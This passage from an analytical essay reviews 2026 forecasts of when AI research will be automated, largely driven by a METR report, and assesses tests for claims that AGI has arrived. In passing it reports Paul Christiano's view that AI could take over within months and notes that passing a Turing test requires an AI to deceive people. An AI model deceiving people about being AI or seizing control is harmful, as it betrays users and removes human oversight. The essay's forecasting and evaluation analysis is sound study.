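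Lifland and Halstead both thought the model was too confident and pushed their own dates later. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland pointed to his record from 2025, when the old model forecast a similar milestone for December 2028 and he said 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology permits, without government limits.

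### From METR's report to 2027

Three months later the project changed its forecast much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of them, with a 50% chance before 2029. They now also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's November report that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

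They took the report to imply that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its previous pace. This matches METR's figures of a 90% increase in pace, about 80% of it due to AI.

Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of an AI-caused acceleration that large by November at less than 4%, and the others' versions had put it even lower. The simple uplift formula shows why. Starting from 2 in August, with a doubling time of 5 months, coding uplift should have reached about 2.5 in November. But under the formula based on Cotra's assumptions, a pace of 1.7 requires an uplift of roughly 4 to 6 across all research work.

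The model produces thousands of simulated futures from different guesses about its inputs. The team responded mainly by keeping only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, just as we crossed out Anna's futures without good agents. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the team also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because in most futures that matched November alone, the speedup had risen faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 over that period.

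They also tried several simpler extrapolations:

| What they extended | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Agreement between methods is persuasive only if their errors are independent. If Anna saw three separate pieces of evidence, each 1.8 times as likely if AGI was soon as if it was not, her odds would be multiplied by 1.8³, or about 5.8, and her probability would rise from 30% to 71%. If the three were really one piece of evidence described in three ways, it should rise only to 44%. The methods in the table rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overrate their models or its benchmarks overstate what the models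 can do, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason.

A deeper problem with filtering is that the model itself may be wrong. When something happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, either an unlikely future has come true or the model is mistaken. If it is mistaken, the few simulations that fit the new data may fit for the wrong reasons, and their later predictions deserve little trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One possible source of error is the December revision, which had moved the dates later largely by assuming that AI would not speed up research much before it could do all the coding.

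### How far to move on evidence that few people have seen

The usual objection to the November forecasts is that the evidence behind them is secret. Cotra says the material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can therefore ask only how likely METR was to reach this conclusion if it was true and if it was false, not how likely the evidence was under each view of the future.

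Suppose METR would report an AI-caused acceleration of this size 80% of the time if it was real, and 10% of the time if it was not. Someone who had given it a 4% chance of being real should now give it 25%, and someone who had given it 20% should now give it 67%. Filtering a model skips this step, since it treats the 1.7 as a fact and discards every future inconsistent with it. A forecaster who trusted the August model should therefore have moved far toward the filtered dates, but not all the way.

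The 1.7 is also the middle of a wide range. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or of 3. Assuming AI causes 80% of the increase, the acceleration from AI alone would be about 1.2 or 2.6. At 1.2, AI would be speeding up progress no more than the team had assumed for May, and most of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

The arrangement let Anthropic withhold the reasons for a conclusion but not reverse the conclusion itself. METR could share its highest-level findings freely, and it had the right to reveal whether they depended significantly on anything Anthropic had removed.

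Davidson accepted that METR, taken at face value, should move forecasts strongly towards earlier automation of AI research. He expected less to follow from that automation than the AI Futures Project did, because a shortage of computing power could still hold back automated researchers. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

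The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a different complaint. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Anthropic had been describing its own acceleration for months, so anyone who believed those descriptions should already have changed their forecast, and the report should have changed it little further. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting. I think his complaint is fair to people who had believed Anthropic, but anyone who had discounted its claims as self-interested had good reason to change their forecast when an outside group agreed.

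### Cotra, Greenblatt and Wiblin

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how easy it is to overcorrect. In January, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A few weeks into the year, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

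By November, the longest horizon METR had reported was about 40 hours, at the top of her January range and well short of her March guess. The comparison is rough because newer models may still raise that figure before the year ends and METR has since changed its tasks. But the February estimate, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, was so imprecise that it was almost as likely if her January forecast was right as if that forecast was far too low. It should therefore have changed her forecast only a little.

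Greenblatt has revised his forecasts in both directions. Early in 2025 he thought there were reasonably strong arguments that a big increase in reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress that year, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. The absence of a large jump was also evidence, just as poor agents would have been evidence for Anna.

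By the following April, he had nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. That raised the odds from 0.18 to about 0.4, so he must have considered the new evidence a little over twice as likely if automation was coming by then than if it wasn't. Some of the evidence favoured early automation, such as agents completing software projects worth months of human work when the results were easy to check. Other evidence pointed the other way. For example, the agents' judgement was poor and improving much more slowly than their other skills. A ratio of about 2 seems sensible for such mixed evidence. He warned that his numbers were unstable and shifted even when he only thought about them for another week.

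In January 2026, Wiblin published a video about why timelines were getting longer, which he later called possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever made. When he reviewed the evidence that July, he sorted each development by whether it had surprised him. Five developments surprised him and pointed to earlier AGI, including useful agents arriving about a year before he expected them and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue. Agents still performed poorly at messy real-world work, which pointed to later AGI. Time horizons were doubling every four months, which impressed him but didn't move his forecast because he had expected it.

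One of the five partly reversed an earlier update. In January he had thought that AI was improving largely by using more and more computing power on each answer, which would eventually make it too expensive to use. Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of a person's even as the tasks got longer. When evidence turns out to be wrong, a forecaster has to undo the update based on it, and few people publicly say they have done so.

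Overall, Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year. Fully automated AI research in 2027 would previously have shocked him, but he came to see it as "imaginable", and 2028 as plausible. He still saw a real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s.

He also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then working for the US government, who wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends". Christiano meant that measurements could no longer rule out such timelines, and he did not say they were likely. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon and thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

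### People with long timelines

Long timelines have become less common among people who follow this evidence closely. Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in June 2025 that AGI was not imminent because models can't learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. The best-known exceptions are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, partly because organizations change slowly. Better coding agents are weak evidence against their view because it doesn't depend on the agents being bad.

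Someone can also accept all the evidence and still have a long timeline. A person who gave AGI by 2030 a 5% chance, and who judged good agents 1.8 times as likely if AGI was soon as if it was not, as Anna did, should now be at about 9%. Moving from 5% to 50% would take evidence that was 19 times as likely if AGI was soon.

Wiblin names four questions that divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away. The questions are how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself, whether current methods can produce abilities such as original insight, how much training on checkable tasks helps with other work, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated researchers. METR's report bears mainly on the last question.

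Progress may also slow if AGI doesn't arrive by about 2030. Computing power for AI has grown partly because chipmakers have moved production away from phones and games. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of the world's chips by then, so this source of growth will run out. A forecaster who accepts this should put more probability on AGI arriving in the next few years and spread the rest over a long period afterward.

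### How good the forecasters' records are

Published predictions of AI progress have been too bullish on some measures and too cautious on others. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters predicted AI's progress in 2025. The respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about twice what the respondents had predicted.

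Greenblatt made a larger error in forecasting how agents would do on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected agents' 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but by April 2026 Redwood Research estimated that it was around 20 times as long.

These misses are weak evidence about who is right about AGI, because revenue and success at software tasks are not AGI. People who think like Ben would also most expect AI to excel at easily checked work. In July, Wiblin decided to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to watch instead whether it could run a café.

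Counting failed predictions can also overstate how much evidence they provide. If one cause, such as better reinforcement learning, raises both revenue and time horizons, twenty forecasts that were too low are closer to one mistake than to twenty. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good after a fast year, whether or not their reasoning was sound.

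## How to test a claim that AGI has or has not arrived

The AI 2027 team could grade its scenario because it contained dates and numbers, which announcements that AGI has arrived usually lack. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, company president Greg Brockman told reporters, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). But he left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified, so no result could prove him wrong.

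Sceptics make loose claims too. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). His bet is closer to a test than Brockman's remark because he could lose it. But he didn't say how long people may search, how many attempts Astra gets, or whether a real eight-year-old must also try the task.

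### From a definition to a test

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That phrase leaves several things open, and anyone testing a system against it has to settle them before seeing any results.

The occupations to be tested should be drawn at random, because an advocate would pick work that favours AI, such as programming, and a sceptic would pick work that doesn't, such as nursing. A fair sample would be 100 occupations, drawn in proportion to the total pay that people earn in them. A reasonable pass mark for outperforming people in "most" work is 59 wins in the 100 trials. A system that outperforms people in exactly half of all work would win 59 or more by luck only 4% of the time, compared with about 18% for 55 or more.

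A claim that AI matches "humans" is vague unless it says which humans. METR's small study of its own software showed that an agent can match outside contractors and still do worse than the people who maintain the code. A test should name its baseline, such as the median person with two years in the job, and measure such people on the same tasks.

A few good demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability. A system that succeeds at 90% of tasks has a 35% chance of completing ten in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a system's success rate is above 90%, a tester would need to see 29 successes in a row. The tasks also have to differ, because an agent that succeeds at a task once will usually succeed at it again.

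The verdict also depends on cost and harness. A system that uses $10,000 of computing to write a $200 report has not outperformed anyone economically, though it might be AGI under a definition that ignores price. The harness alone can decide the verdict, as it nearly did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Testers should therefore approve one harness for all the tasks before the company sees any of them.

The tasks should be new and secret, because a company can train its model on any task it has seen. Secrecy makes the test harder for outsiders to check, but testers can publish the tasks afterward. The judges should not know whether a person or a machine did the work, and their pay should not depend on what they decide.

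### Rating the definitions themselves

Some definitions of AGI are much easier to turn into a test than others. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration at a Mexican university, has built a procedure that compares them by rating each one high, partial or low on five criteria. Can different people run the test and get the same result? Does the definition require breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing how a system performs? Does it say whether the system must act autonomously? Does it state precisely whom or what the system must match? Does its meaning stay the same over time, so that results from different years can be compared?

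The autonomy criterion rates whether a definition is clear enough about autonomy for a judge to apply it, not how much autonomy it requires. A definition that explicitly accepts a chatbot that waits for prompts therefore gets a high rating.

| Criterion | "Matches people at most cognitive tasks" | OpenAI's charter | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
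| Repeatable test | Partial | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Breadth | Low | Partial | High | High | High |
| Position on autonomy | Low | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| Standard of comparison | Low | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Stability over time | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

No definition gets a high rating for stability. Chollet's falls short because ARC's organizers made the second version of the puzzles much harder than the first. They did so openly and for good reasons, but scores on the two versions can't be compared. The definition by Morris and colleagues gets only a partial rating for repeatability because they described what a set of tests should be like but didn't supply one.

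Aguilera Briones adds a governance audit, which has no rating. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who decides whether a system has met it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and could gain either from announcing AGI, which helps to raise money, or from delaying the announcement, which helps to avoid regulation. Nobody is responsible for certifying the result, and OpenAI can revise the text without a public procedure. The audit does not establish OpenAI's motives, and a company's definition can be a good one.

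The framework can be tried on the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim holds under the loosest definition if one accepts the list of tasks as broad enough. It fails under the ten-ability definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires AI to match that adult on every ability. Judging the claim under the economic definition would require data on how much work AI has replaced. A claim like this sounds strong because it combines the demanding standard of one definition with the easy tasks of another.

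The ratings are one person's opinion. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and gave all the marks, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. Aguilera Briones also assembled the loosest definition from common phrases, so its low marks are unsurprising.

Agreement between raters would be easy to test. Two people could separately rate the five definitions, each giving 25 marks. If both guessed, using high, partial and low as often as the table does, they would agree on about 40% of the marks. Agreement on 60% would be only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the framework would need clearer rules.

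The right test also depends on its purpose. The framework is meant for settling public disputes, where a false "yes" and a false "no" are both harmful. A test that triggers safety precautions should trigger them early, even if that means some false alarms. A company could sensibly apply its strictest security to a system that fails every test of AGI described here.

### Two hours with a suspicious judge

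In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025. A harder version lasts two hours, allows pictures and audio files, and uses judges who are trying to expose the machine.

In a two-hour conversation, a judge has time to teach the machine a made-up card game, return to something it said at the start, and ask why a joke is funny. A system that passes this test with many judges must be broadly competent. But it might still lack the long-term memory needed to learn a job, and the test wouldn't reveal this because the whole conversation fits in the system's prompt.

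A capable system could also fail the test for reasons unrelated to its ability. To pass as human, it would have to type slowly, get long multiplications wrong and invent a personal history. Companies train their models to admit to being AI when someone sincerely asks, and a model that did so here would fail. The test therefore measures skill at deception, which most employers don't want, as well as ability.

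Ng (2026), an AI researcher and educator, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the machine does not have to pass as human. He bases it on the public's expectation that AGI will do most or all knowledge work. A judge designs several days of work at a computer, which can include training and feedback, and the machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. This would expose an agent that repeats a mistake days after someone corrected it. A single judge who chose programming would learn little about generality, so the test needs many jobs and many judges.

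### Four conditions and a model Ferrari

The best-known forecasting question about the date of AGI is on Metaculus, where Barnett posted it in 2020. It requires a single AI system to meet four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with no subject below 75%. It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robot hands and the instructions.

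These rules have three advantages over most claims: they have been in place since 2020, they rule out a collection of separate specialist systems, and they don't let a high score on one part make up for failure on another. But the exam and programming questions have been public for years, so models have probably seen many of them in training. The car condition excludes any system without good control of robot hands, and it would also exclude a paralysed physicist. When a system first meets all four conditions may therefore depend more on progress in robotics than on gains in intelligence.

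In October 2025 the forecasters' estimate was October 2033. By early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed 15 April 2030, three and a half years earlier. A copy of the question on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, has shown 2036. The gap between the two sites is smaller than it looks because Manifold reports an average date, which a few bets on the distant future can pull later, while Metaculus reports a median.

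A system might also meet the four conditions and still not seem like AGI. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives the example of a rigid model that can't create new abilities for itself. Bettors put the chance that the Metaculus question is too weak at 76%, but there were only a handful of them. The market's creator will also decide the answer subjectively, by whether the system that meets the conditions feels like AGI.

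### Looking for one thing it can't do

Shane Legg proposes a two-stage test with no fixed list of tasks for a company to train on. First, the system tries a broad set of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. If it passes, a team gets weeks or months to find any other such task at which it fails. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system AGI in the minimal sense. Walsh's bet is an informal version of the second stage.

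The leading models of 2026 fail this test. They still make mistakes on simple questions about pictures when they have to be right every time. In a more serious failure at Epoch AI, Astra misinterpreted its own faulty experiment.

People would also fail some tasks, though. If the team tried 2,000 ordinary tasks on a typical adult who had a 99% chance of managing each, she would fail about 20. By the same standard, no human would count as generally intelligent. The team could correct for this by running the same search on, say, ten ordinary adults, counting only tasks that at least nine of them can do, and checking whether the machine's failures are more numerous or more damaging than theirs.

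Even with this correction, the search could lead the team to reject a useful general system because of one odd weakness in vision. The team could also accept a system too easily after trying only short tasks, which would not reveal that an agent handles its thousandth insurance claim no better than its first.

### Physics without Einstein

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a test of originality. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as suggesting that someone train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He was still recommending an Einstein test in October, when he said he expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

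The rules have changed in retelling. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the training material stops at 1901 and the targets are Einstein's 1905 papers. With a 1911 cutoff, the AI would start with an important part of general relativity, because Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and used it to predict that gravity bends light. An AI trained only on material up to 1901 would lack experiments on light and electrons that Philipp Lenard published in 1902 and Einstein used in 1905.

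Developers have begun to train models on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one, and another, called Talkie, was trained only on text up to 1930. These models are far from producing new physics. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the basic version of Talkie scored 20% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98%. Most of that gap probably comes from size and training, since a small modern model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored only 26%. But a much bigger model needs much more text, and the supply from before 1911 is limited.

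It is also difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. One misdated book or modern preface could reveal the answer. The bigger problem is reinforcement learning, which has made recent models good at long reasoning. People who know about relativity wrote the practice problems, so the problems could reveal it too. A strict version of the test would need thousands of problems built entirely from old material, and if the model then failed, the cause might be poor practice problems.

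The result would be fairly easy to judge. Astronomers knew before 1911 that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory explains, and general relativity accounts for the difference. The AI should have to submit only one theory, because if it produced 10,000 and modern physicists picked out the right one, the physicists would be supplying the judgement that the test is meant to measure.

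Passing this test would be very strong evidence that AI can have original ideas, which many critics doubt. It would not show that the same system could run a café or learn the work of a claims desk. Nearly everyone would fail the test, including most physics professors, so it suits Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI but is almost no use for testing Legg's.

### Whether a company would rather lose its staff or its AI

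The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone is a replacement test. This type of test has an advantage over a list of tasks because an AI that replaces a company's engineers must do all their work, including the parts nobody thought to write down.

But people would also rather lose their staff than many things that aren't intelligent. Even in 1995, most banks could have managed longer without tellers than without computers. Suppose an AI company produces 100 units of work a week with both its engineers and its AI, 30 with the AI alone, and 20 with the engineers alone. It would rather keep the AI, so the AI passes the test, even though the company would lose 70% of its output without the engineers. Ajeya Cotra's stricter version, in which the company may lose less than a quarter of its speed, avoids this problem because the AI alone would have to produce more than 75 units.

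A capable system can also fail any version of the test, because a hospital or a bank may need people to sign documents and take legal responsibility, however good its AI is. Passing in one department doesn't show that a system would pass in others, so a test of AGI would have to cover most kinds of work.

No company is likely to dismiss everyone as an experiment, so in practice the test relies on asking managers what would happen. Comparing a week when the AI service is down with a week when most of the engineers are on holiday would give better evidence. Even that comparison would overstate what the AI can do alone, because the engineers would leave plans behind. A three-month absence would be much more informative, but it would also be much harder to arrange.

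### What happened to the expert panel

Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so for years a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from 2019, when OpenAI offered to license "pre-AGI technologies", through the reported $100 billion profit test, to the clause's apparent end.

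In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any AGI declaration it made. This was a sensible change because Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI, so an early declaration would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. As late as 27 February 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged.

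Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the deal. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive and runs through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". There is no mention of an AGI trigger or a panel in the announcement. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more careful, noting that it is unclear from the public documents whether the panel still has any function. Brockman's remark in September that contracts no longer depend on the term AGI supports Willison's reading.

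The best-known formal arrangement for certifying AGI seems to have lapsed about four months before OpenAI's president said that AGI was here. His claim no longer costs Microsoft anything, which removes one reason for suspicion but also means that nobody has a contractual reason to check it. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

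A new panel would help only if it had a good test to apply. Even independent judges, if they had to apply the $100 billion rule, would certify a narrow product that sold very well and reject a general one that its makers gave away. The panel would also have to publish its criteria and reasons, because outsiders could not read the old contract in full or appeal a ruling.

### Two claims that could fail

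Brockman's claim relied on OpenAI's looser wording, "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans he meant, smarter at what, and with which tools. Even the ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman cited, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Using the charter instead, and leaving out physical work, his claim could become:

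*GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI sold it in September 2026 and in a single harness, outperforms the median person with two years' experience in at least 59 of 100 desk occupations, drawn at random in proportion to total pay. Each trial lasts a month after the training a new employee would get, costs no more than that person's wages, and ends with supervisors grading the work without knowing who did it.*

Astra would probably fail. It completed only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, although those projects include a lot of design and animation, and many desk jobs are easier for it. Brockman might reply that the bar is too high and that a typical new employee is a fairer comparison. He could legitimately make that change before the trials began. Either way, the testers should publish the number of occupations in which the system won, because a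 system that won in 40 would fail the test but still have an enormous effect on the economy.

Gary Marcus's objection that Astra's success in mathematics says little about fields such as cancer research is a good example of the opposite claim. He may be right. But the objection lets a sceptic discount every success that a computer can check, and success in cancer research can take a decade to confirm. A version with a deadline would be:

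*Take two secret sets of 100 tasks, on each of which the best current model succeeds 20% of the time. A program can score the first set, but only human experts can judge the second. Over two years, progress on the second set will be less than half as fast.*

Odds are a fair way to compare speeds of improvement, because percentage gains shrink as the success rate nears 100%. A success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. If the model reaches 80% on the scored tasks, its odds rise to 4, which is 16 times as high, or four doublings. Improving half as fast on the judged tasks would mean two doublings, which would raise the odds from 0.25 to 1 and the success rate to 50%. Marcus's side would win if the model ended below 50% on the judged tasks and lose if it ended above. If the success rate on the scored tasks rose only from 20% to 30%, the result would mean little, since a rate measured on 100 tasks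 has a margin of error of about nine points.

Recent results suggest that this bet would be risky for the sceptics. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The odds of success doubled nearly five times in those 13 months. For progress on scored tasks to have been more than twice as fast, their success rate would have had to rise from 20% to more than 99%. But part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better harnesses, and companies may have trained on similar projects. The testers would have to keep the harness fixed and choose kinds of tasks that nobody sells for training.

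### Where the tests stand

The table gives the latest readings as of early December 2026, including the ten-ability score from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Test | Current reading | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 | Many trained judges who do no better than chance over two hours |
| Metaculus's four conditions | Open, with an estimate of April 2030 | One system that meets all four, including the model car |
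| Legg's search | Failed, on simple pictures and on judgement | Months of searching that turn up no more failures than in ordinary adults |
| Hassabis's Einstein test | Models built from old text still know too little | A single submitted theory that explains Mercury's orbit |
| Staff or AI | METR judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research | A leading company that loses little speed during a long absence of its researchers |
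| Independent panel | Apparently lapsed in April 2026 | A new panel with published criteria and no stake |
| Ten tested abilities | 57% for GPT-5, a 2025 model | A score for a late 2026 model, above all on memory storage |
| Astra in 100 desk jobs | Untested, but probably a failure | Wins in at least 59 occupations |
| Scored and judged tasks | Untested, though judged freelance work has improved fast | Two years of results on secret tasks |

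A reader who meets a new claim that AGI has arrived, or that it is nowhere near, can ask:

1. Which definition does the claim use, and did the speaker choose it before seeing the results?
2. Which system is it about? A model, a model in a special harness and a company's whole set of products can get different verdicts.
3. How often does the system succeed, over how many different tasks, and at what cost?
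4. Compared with whom? An average adult, a new employee and a top expert set very different standards.
5. What did people who hold the opposite view predict? If they expected the same result, it can't settle the argument.
6. Who gains if others believe it, and has anyone without that interest checked?
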